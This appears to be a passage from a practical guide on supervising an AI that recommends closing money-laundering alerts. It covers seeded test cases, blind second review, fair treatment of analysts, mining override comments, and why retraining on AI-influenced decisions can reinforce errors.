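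Cigna sends a distinctive letter after each PxDx denial, and three of the six plaintiffs lost their PxDx claims because Cigna had no such letter on file for them. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and the court's schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

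### Four indicators and their two explanations

Few logs contain anything as extreme as 1.2 seconds. Most of the figures that managers watch have both an innocent and a worrying explanation, as these invented examples illustrate:

| Figure in the log | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst overrides 1% of recommended closures | The AI is right about nearly all of them | The analyst agrees unless the error is glaring | Test the analyst on alerts where the AI is wrong |
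| Half of an analyst's reviews take under 40 seconds | Many are transfers between a customer's own accounts, which are quick to check | The analyst closes alerts without reading them | See whether complicated files take longer |
| Sixty notes in a month say "matches invoice on file" | Sixty payments did match invoices | The analyst pastes the sentence every time | Open ten of the invoices |
| Two analysts agree on 95% of alerts | Most alerts are easy | Both close almost everything | Look only at alerts that at least one of them escalated |

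A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because most of the overrides that pharmacists checked at the Riyadh hospitals were appropriate. Long review times can also mislead, since an analyst may open a file and then leave their desk.

Agreement between analysts is the easiest of the four to overrate. Suppose two analysts each close 97% of alerts, choosing at random. They will still agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

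κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If analysts agree on 95% of alerts and chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement, κ is (0.95 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.14, which is only a little better than chance. Their high agreement may therefore come almost entirely from their habit of closing alerts.

These indicators are easy to collect, and a sudden change in one is a good reason to inspect some files. They make poor targets, though, because analysts can meet them without reviewing more carefully. If a bank requires an override rate of at least 2% and two minutes per review, analysts can escalate a few harmless alerts and leave each file open until the time has passed.

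### How to build a seeded case

A seeded case is an alert with a known correct answer that the bank places in the normal queue to test reviewers. To see whether analysts catch wrong closures, the desk needs seeded cases that are suspicious but come with a recommendation to close.

1. Choose an old alert that investigators confirmed as suspicious. Two experienced people should read the file separately, and the desk should use it only if both would escalate it.
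2. Change the names, account numbers, dates and amounts so that nobody recognises the case, then check that the new details fit together. An analyst who looks up an invented shop in the public business register will find nothing, so the file needs its own copy of a register entry.
3. Run the AI on the altered file and keep the case only if the AI recommends closing it. The test then contains a mistake that the AI really makes, with the rationale that it really writes.
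4. Mark the alert as a test in a field that analysts can't see, and release it at a random time.
5. Stop the case as soon as the analyst submits a disposition or tries to contact anyone about it. The software must block it from investigators' queues, SAR filings, customer risk ratings and the data that the bank uses to retrain the AI.
6. Tell the analyst straight away that the alert was a test, whether they caught the error, and which fact should have decided it.

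The blocks in step 5 need a trial run before the first test, because a SAR about an invented customer would be a false report to the government. The bank should keep the test records, clearly labelled, and leave them out of its counts of real alerts. Some old files will have led to confidential SARs, so only staff with permission to see those reports should prepare the test cases.

The file must contain evidence that a careful analyst could find. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, as well as on the overseer's ability and the means to intervene. If an analyst missed that the shop had shut, but nothing in the shopkeeper's file or the business register showed it, the cause would be a gap in the bank's data rather than a lapse of attention.

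If the AI was wrong to close every case in the test, an analyst can get a perfect score by escalating everything. The desk should therefore compare each analyst's catch rate with the share of their real escalations that investigators found needless, or add some seeded cases that the AI was right to close.

### What 180 seeded cases reveal

Suppose the desk seeds nine wrong closures a day for 20 working days, which adds well under an hour of review a day. Analysts see 180 of them and catch 126, or 70%. Chance affects this result, so the bank should calculate a range as well. Wilson's formula for a proportion p from n cases is

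[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 180 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is about 63% to 76%.

The bank can also use the catch rate to estimate how many wrong closures the AI recommends, which it could not otherwise know. If investigators confirm that analysts correctly override 4.2 real closures a day, and analysts catch 70% of wrong closures, the AI must be recommending about 4.2 / 0.7 = 6 wrong closures a day. Analysts are missing about 1.8 of these, or between 1.3 and 2.5 using the ends of the range.

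This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. They may well be easier, because the bank builds them from cases that someone has already caught. If so, analysts catch less than 70% of the real errors and miss more laundering than estimated.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find things more reliably when they are less rare. Without seeding, 6 of 900 recommended closures are wrong, or one in 150. Adding nine seeded errors makes it 15 of 909, or about one in 61. The 70% may therefore overstate how reliably analysts catch errors in normal work.

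### Evidence from airports and rare-target experiments

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message immediately explains that the threat was false. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require such systems and use them to identify weak screeners. They add that the images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A test alert planted in a compliance queue would have the same weakness if the dates in its file didn't match.

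Screeners have serious trouble finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists, though these are the worst figures, not typical ones. It is less clear whether false threats help screeners find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and they report that airports use false threats mainly for training and monitoring.

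In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. When the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered through the session, the share of all displays with a T rose from 10% to 25%. That is about the same proportional increase as at the alert desk, where targets are far rarer.

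Another experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students as they looked for either a T or an O. They found 75.6% of the targets in ordinary displays when insertions were used and 68.0% when they weren't. With the insertions, students looked sooner at letters that resembled the more frequently inserted target, but they didn't examine more letters before giving up. A final experiment suggested that the insertions helped by making targets seem more common, rather than by providing feedback.

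The benefit was also narrow, in that when every inserted target was of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. If the desk seeds only cases like the shopkeeper's, its analysts may get better at spotting split cash deposits but not shell companies. Seeded cases should cover every laundering pattern the bank knows about, including the rarest.

Feedback on ordinary cases can do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing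 to find. Software that praises an analyst after each correct closure would send the same message 149 times in 150. The desk should save immediate feedback for seeded cases, where it is a reminder that the AI makes mistakes.

The average shift may be too high, because Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%, and all of them had people look at displays rather than read files with an AI's advice attached.

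Lapses of attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the desk always released its tests at ten in the morning, it would learn little about how well reviewers catch errors in the late afternoon.

A bank can check whether seeding makes its analysts more attentive by comparing the number of real overrides in months with and without it. If the catch rate is 50% without seeding and 70% with it, analysts will correct about 60 real wrong closures in 20 days without seeding and 84 with it. If the bank then seeds permanently, 70% fairly describes the desk's normal performance, provided the tests are realistic. If the bank stops seeding, continuing to quote 70% would be misleading.

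### Blind second review

Seeded cases can test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To look for others, the desk can draw a random sample of finished alerts and have a second analyst review each one from the beginning. The second analyst should not see the AI's recommendation or the first analyst's decision or notes.

Hiding the first decision from the second analyst matters because people defer to colleagues. The breast-screening radiologists deferred to colleagues even more than to an AI. A second analyst who sees "closed by Analyst 27" may also hesitate to embarrass Analyst 27. If the second analyst agrees for either reason, the agreement is weak evidence that the alert should have been closed.

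The software should hide the first analyst's disposition and show the second analyst the file as it stood when the first review began, because a later account restriction or investigator's message would reveal that the first analyst had escalated the alert. It should also mix the sample into the second analyst's normal work so that the analyst doesn't take special care with it.

If the two analysts disagree, a third person should read the file and both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them, because either analyst could be wrong.

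Second review measures the catch rate slowly because it turns up few errors. Suppose the desk reviews 45 recommended closures a second time each day, or 900 in 20 days. About six of those recommendations were wrong before the first review. If the first analysts caught 70% of them, about two remain, and the second analysts will probably find one. Seeding over the same 20 days provides 180 known errors.

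But that one alert could be more useful to the bank than another seeded case, because it is a real mistake that both the AI and an analyst missed. It may involve a laundering method that nobody had thought to test, and the desk can turn it into new seeded cases. Second reviewers also find alerts that the first analyst escalated needlessly, which seeded wrong closures can't reveal.

Repeating every review would be expensive, and research on pairs of searchers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the problem of missed rare targets and another in which it did not.

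### Fair treatment of the analysts

Analysts should know that the desk uses seeded cases, roughly how many, and who sees the results, but they don't need to know when the next one will arrive. If the bank kept the programme secret, analysts would probably discover it after the first odd-looking file, and might then treat any unusual real alert as a test.

Results for one person are much less certain than results for the team. With ten analysts, 180 seeded cases come to 18 each. An analyst who catches nine of them scores 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 71%, so that person may be as good as the team average.

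A monthly pass mark is therefore risky with so few cases. Becker and colleagues report that airport screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. Suppose the desk did the same for anyone who caught fewer than half of their 18 monthly cases. An analyst with a true catch rate of 70% would fail in about 2% of months through bad luck. With ten such analysts, the rule would send someone to training by mistake two or three times a year. That is tolerable if the training is short and useful, but not if a failure affects pay or goes on a disciplinary record. Six months of results, or 108 cases each, would be a much fairer basis for judging an analyst.

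The software should assign seeded cases at random so that the hardest ones don't all go to the same analyst, and managers should review the results by case before reviewing them by person. If eight of ten analysts miss the same error, the cause is probably the screen, the training or the time available. If one analyst misses errors that nearly everyone else catches, and the log shows that the analyst didn't open the transaction lists, it makes sense to talk to that analyst.

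The bank should also avoid rewarding speed so heavily that accuracy hardly counts. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. The article mentions no equivalent for mistakes. Scoring analysts this way gives them a reason to read less, and it would be unfair for the bank to blame them for errors caused by the pace it set.

Finally, analysts need a way to challenge the official answer. The people who prepared a seeded case may have overlooked an innocent explanation, or created one by accident when they changed the dates. If an analyst's objection is right, the desk should remove the case from everyone's score and either correct the case or stop using it.

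## How to use the stored records to correct the AI and answer examiners

Seeded cases measure how well analysts catch the AI's errors, while the records of real alerts can help the bank find out why the AI makes those errors. An analyst's override and the reason for it often point to a fixable fault, such as an outdated data source. But if the bank retrains its AI on analysts' past decisions, the AI may learn the mistakes that the analysts missed.

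### Three searches on the desk's records

| Task | Fields to search by | What to read in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one decision to an examiner | Alert number | Every field, any corrections, and the documents as they stood that day |
| Find closures made under a faulty version | Model version, AI's recommendation, final disposition, customer type, date the bank last confirmed that the business was trading | Amount, reason code, evidence opened |
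| Spot a sudden rise in one reason code | Reason code, customer type, date, AI's recommendation | Analysts' notes, and the number of closures recommended for the same customer type |

The customer type and the date of the last trading check come from the customer profile, so the software should copy both into the record on the day of the alert.

For the first search, suppose an examiner asks why the bank escalated the shopkeeper's alert when the AI was 91% confident about closing it. The record has the AI's rationale, the analyst's earlier judgement and the register entry that contradicted the AI. Running the AI again would be a poor substitute, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The bank also needs the policies that applied on the day. The design by Torres and colleagues gives each policy document a version and a timestamp so that the AI retrieves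 the latest one in force, but the bank must also keep superseded versions to reconstruct old decisions.

The second search starts with a known fault. Suppose the desk discovers that version 14 of the AI's instructions, in use for 20 working days, omitted a line about checking whether a business still trades. During those days the AI recommended about 18,000 closures, and analysts accepted nearly all of them. Rereading them all at five minutes each would take about 1,500 hours. If only 400 of them concern businesses that the bank had not confirmed as open in the past year, rereading those would take about 33 hours, and the bank can start with the largest sums.

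This search fails if the AI changes but its version number does not. Steptoe notes that, under the OCC's framework, validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or outside suppliers alter its behaviour. Examiners may also ask whether vendors must warn a bank before changing how their AI works, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). A bank can also check for unannounced changes by running the same 50 old alerts through the AI every night. If many of the answers change at once, the bank should record a new version from that date, even if the vendor's version number stays the same.

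The third search is for faults that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose analysts usually use the code "customer information out of date" to override two recommended closures a week for small shops, and one week they use it nine times. If such cases arise independently, nine or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 4,200. But the desk will watch many combinations of code and customer type. With 20 combinations that each average two overrides a week, a warning set at six would go off by chance about once every three weeks, and one set at nine about once in four years.

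The desk should also check whether the AI recommended closing more small-shop alerts that week, since more recommendations would produce more overrides even if the AI had got no worse. If the number was normal, the notes may show the cause. For example, all nine analysts' notes might mention the business register because the bank's automatic feed from it stopped on Monday.

### How hospitals found broken rules in override comments

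The best evidence that overrides reveal faults comes from rule-based hospital alerts. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied the comments doctors left when overriding alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Of 282 rules that had produced alerts over nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these, a researcher read up to 50 comments and compared them with patients' records and the rule's logic.

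The team classified 62 of the 120 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable, together 27% of all active rules. A single alert that contradicted a rule's own logic was enough to classify the rule as broken, but some of the faults were large. One rule, meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin (a heart drug), also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for example because the blood sample was spoiled. After staff corrected the rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

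Another rule prompted doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, in patients who used it only as eye drops. Staff excluded the eye drops from the rule, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly. The correction was still worthwhile for the doctors who had been getting the wrong advice.

The researchers then tested three quick ways of picking out faulty rules:

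| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 |

A random choice would have found about 12, so comment frequency was a worse guide than chance. The classifier barely beat the word list and took much more work to set up. The hospital group chose a simpler arrangement, a daily email to the team that maintains the rules. It contains all the previous day's comments, with the irritated ones highlighted. This can expose a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which a chart of alert counts would miss because the counts never change.

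A bank's analysts may write fewer candid comments because they know an examiner could read their notes. Aaron and colleagues recommend putting a contact link inside each alert. A "report a problem with the AI" button for analysts could serve the same purpose and keep complaints about the software out of the customer's file.

### Summarising thousands of comments with a language model

Reading every comment is impractical at a larger scale. Doctors and nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could summarise them. The researchers chose eight alerts and 3,919 comments, after removing empty entries and ones such as "ok". Two physicians each wrote a summary for every alert, and GPT-4 wrote a third. Five specialists in hospital alerts then rated the summaries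 from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, and the physicians' scored 2.7. Scores for clarity and accuracy were similar, and the raters found no invented reasons. The abstract also calls the AI's summaries significantly more useful, but the difference (4.0 against 3.9) did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. The physicians made the kind of mistakes people make when reading long lists. For an alert about preventing blood clots, one took "ambulatory" to mean an outpatient clinic, when the comments meant that the patient was walking around.

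The AI was sometimes too vague to be helpful. For example, one of its categories was "specific medical circumstances", whereas a physician had written that a particular time check in an alert was inaccurate, so a programmer would know what to fix. The researchers estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost only $8.17, but they did not study whether the summaries led anyone to change an alert.

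Even the better completeness score was close to the middle of the scale, and a summary is most likely to omit a rare comment. At the invented desk, that might be the only note about a new laundering method. The desk has about ten overridden closures a day, few enough for a supervisor to read in full. A larger bank could use a model to group the notes, as long as each group links to the originals.

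### Finding the cause of a sudden rise

A count can reveal where a problem is without explaining it. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe a three-stage method that they used on about 1,500 types of hospital alert at the Mayo Clinic:

1. **Screen:** they listed every alert that interrupted staff in the first half of 2023 and that staff then overrode.
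2. **Identify:** they ranked the alerts by number of overrides, looked for sudden changes, and asked a panel of more than thirty specialists to explain the worst ones.
3. **Correct:** they chose which alerts to change, compared possible solutions and recommended who should be responsible for each alert.

Of the 1,500 alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff had overridden eight of these alerts at a steady rate for months, while overrides of the other three had risen sharply. One of the three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Overrides of this alert jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and the panel did not know why.

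Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff revealed that the clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that nurses there, many of them new, felt that checking isolation rules was the infection-control team's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to that team, without interrupting anyone. They give no count of overrides after a redesign, so the case is stronger evidence for why staff overrode the alert than for whether the recommended change works.

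A bank should talk to its analysts before changing the model. A jump in overrides with the reason "no document explains the source of the money" might mean that the AI has got worse, but it might also follow a new bank policy or a training session. Sorting the overrides by office, team and shift, as Al Wahsh and colleagues did by site and role, helps separate these explanations.

None of these methods will find a wrong closure that every analyst accepts.

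### Why past decisions are poor training labels

To retrain a model, developers give it old cases with the correct answers, called labels. The desk produces 1,000 final dispositions a day, but they are unreliable as labels because the analysts had usually seen the AI's recommendation and sometimes copied it.

The desk also investigates only the alerts that somebody escalates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias. If only some patients receive the definitive examination, a test's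 accuracy can look better or worse than it is.

Even an investigation seldom establishes whether laundering took place. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained models on claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. Their 148 laundering cases were claims that the insurer had refused and reported to the authorities, not crimes that a court had confirmed. The company settles 99.9% of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. The best model put nearly two-thirds of the known cases among the 2–6% of claims it ranked riskiest, so it can help find similar cases, but it can't show how much laundering the insurer has never suspected.

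*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) names two practices that make a model reproduce the bias in past decisions: training it to predict the human's decision, and assuming a negative outcome for everyone the human did not select. A bank that labels every closed alert "innocent" does both. Labelling every escalated alert "suspicious" causes the opposite error, because 76 of the AI's 100 daily escalations are needless.

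### How retraining can reinforce an error

Suppose 100 alerts look identical to the AI. Each involves cash deposits that match last year's takings at a shop whose trading status the bank has not checked for a year. In 20 cases, the shop has shut and the money is suspicious. The AI recommends closing all 100 alerts. Analysts catch half the errors and escalate those 10 alerts, so the labels are 10 "escalate" and 90 "close".

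The model would escalate such alerts if it estimated that at least 15% were suspicious. The true figure is 20%, but the labels teach it 10%, so it goes on recommending closure, now with more confidence. If that confidence makes analysts catch only 40% of the errors in the next 100 alerts, the results are as follows:

| | First 100 alerts | Next 100, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Truly suspicious | 20 | 20 |
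| Escalated by analysts | 10 | 8 |
| Share that the labels show as suspicious | 10% | 8% |
| AI's accuracy according to the labels | 90% | 92% |
| AI's real accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The AI appears to be improving because analysts are correcting it less often. A manager who saw only the 92% might reduce human review.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in simulations with intensive-care records. Each year they retrained a model that predicted which patients would die within 48 hours. They assumed that doctors might stop trying to save a patient whom the model wrongly predicted would die, and that the patient's death would then be recorded as if the prediction had been correct. The model got worse over the years, although its performance against the recorded labels could look stable or even improve.

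The simulation mostly assumed that people accepted every error the model made, which is harsher than a desk where analysts catch half. When Adam and colleagues let people correct some of the errors at random, the model deteriorated less than when they adjusted its threshold to produce equally few errors. So human corrections help even when they are incomplete. More elaborate techniques for learning from unreliable labels could not handle the damage because the errors were systematic.

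### Better labels

Blind second review gives the bank labels that the AI did not influence. These labels can help even if analysts miss some suspicious alerts. If analysts who can't see the AI's recommendation find 16 of the 20 suspicious alerts, they label 16% of all alerts suspicious, which is enough to make the model start escalating. But a random sample contains perhaps nine wrong closures in three months at the rates assumed for the desk. That is too few to train on, so the bank should mainly use the blind labels to test a retrained model before it goes live.

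Judgements that analysts locked in before seeing the AI's recommendation are more plentiful, but they share the analysts' blind spots. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines known outcomes with human decisions on which experts are consistent. This approach did best in most of the paper's simulations, though it had a failure case. The desk should apply it only to judgements made without the AI, because analysts who all follow the same recommendation will also be consistent.

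Later events can correct old labels. An investigator may clear a customer, or a closed account may turn up in a fraud case a year later. The bank should store these outcomes with their dates and sources, and use three labels: suspicious, cleared and unknown. Most closed alerts belong under "unknown". *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that authorities give banks little feedback on reported transactions, so even "suspicious" usually means only that the bank suspected something.

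In the example of the 100 shops, however, retraining is the wrong remedy because nothing in the files distinguishes the shops that have shut from those that are open. A retrained model could only escalate all 100 or none. With a current business register, the model could distinguish them. The reason code "customer information out of date" shows the need for current data, which an "escalate" label alone would not.

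### From a finding to a change

Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme shows how to turn such findings into repairs. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes its ten-step process. Volunteers examined an alert's logic, history and override comments and talked to its users, then changed, tested and monitored the alert. In two rounds of about three months, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They modified 42, turned off ten and left 32 unchanged.

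The number of alerts fell by about 71,000 a week, or 15%. More than half of the drop came from turning off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness. The programme gave points and prizes, partly for tackling the most burdensome alerts. A bank should not copy that incentive, because staff could most easily reduce money-laundering alerts by turning off the checks for laundering.

At the invented desk, a supervisor could read the overrides daily and the counts weekly. A monthly meeting of the supervisor, two analysts, a compliance officer and the model's owner would then decide on changes. The numbers below are starting points that the desk should adjust:

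| Finding | Change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The same new fact appears in five "other" notes in a month | Add a reason code | Supervisor |
| Nobody has used a code for six months, or half of its checked entries prove untrue | Retire or reword the code, but keep it in old records | Supervisor |
| A data source is missing or out of date | Repair it, and withhold the AI's recommendation on affected alerts until then | Owner of the data source |
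| A fixed rule keeps flagging the same harmless pattern | Narrow the rule after checking a sample of what it would no longer flag | Compliance officer |
| Case files confirm that the AI repeats a mistake | Change its instructions or retrain it, then test it on old alerts | Model's owner, with the compliance officer's approval |

The test in the last row should include alerts that the old version handled correctly, because a new instruction that fixes one kind of case can cause errors in another. McCoy and colleagues recommend making one or a few changes at a time and keeping earlier versions, so that staff can undo a change that goes wrong. After any repair to the AI, the desk should run the second search to find closures the old version got wrong.

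Analysts are more likely to write useful reasons if they see the results. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may write more substantial comments if they expect somebody to use them, though they did not test this. A specific message takes little effort: "Your note on alert 0412 helped us find that the register feed had stopped. We repaired it on Thursday." When a suggestion is rejected at the meeting, the analyst should also hear why.

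### Retention, confidentiality and reviewers' privacy

In the US, keeping closed alerts and their notes for five years is a sensible default. The five-year rule for documents supporting a filed SAR does not cover these notes, but deleting them early would save little and would make the second search impossible if a fault were found later. The bank must keep old instructions, policies and code lists for as long as any record refers to them, and suspend deletion when an examiner or court asks for the records. In Europe, the GDPR requires an organisation to delete personal data once it no longer needs them, so the bank has to justify how long it keeps each kind of record.

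SAR confidentiality limits who may search the outcomes. US law forbids a bank to disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal its existence. A report that lists "one car dealer in Dover, one SAR filed" could identify the customer without naming them. The software should therefore store filing decisions apart from the review record, restrict access to them, and suppress very small counts in general reports. The message thanking an analyst should not mention whether the bank filed a report. Before sending notes or outcomes to an outside AI company for summarising or retraining, the bank needs legal advice on whether that counts as disclosure. In health care, Vanderbilt ran GPT-4 in a protected environment approved for patient data.

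The records also track analysts closely, down to the second they opened each file. Most searches for faults in the AI do not need names, so the software can replace them with codes and let only a few people look up identities. Those people should have a good reason to do so, such as an examiner's question about one decision, and should not look up names to help a manager monitor analysts' breaks. The bank should tell analysts what it records and who can see it, and could delete the detailed log of clicks after a year while keeping the disposition, the reason and the reviewer's identity. If analysts expect managers to search their notes for grounds to discipline them, they will write reasons that protect themselves, and the bank will lose its best source of information about the AI's faults.
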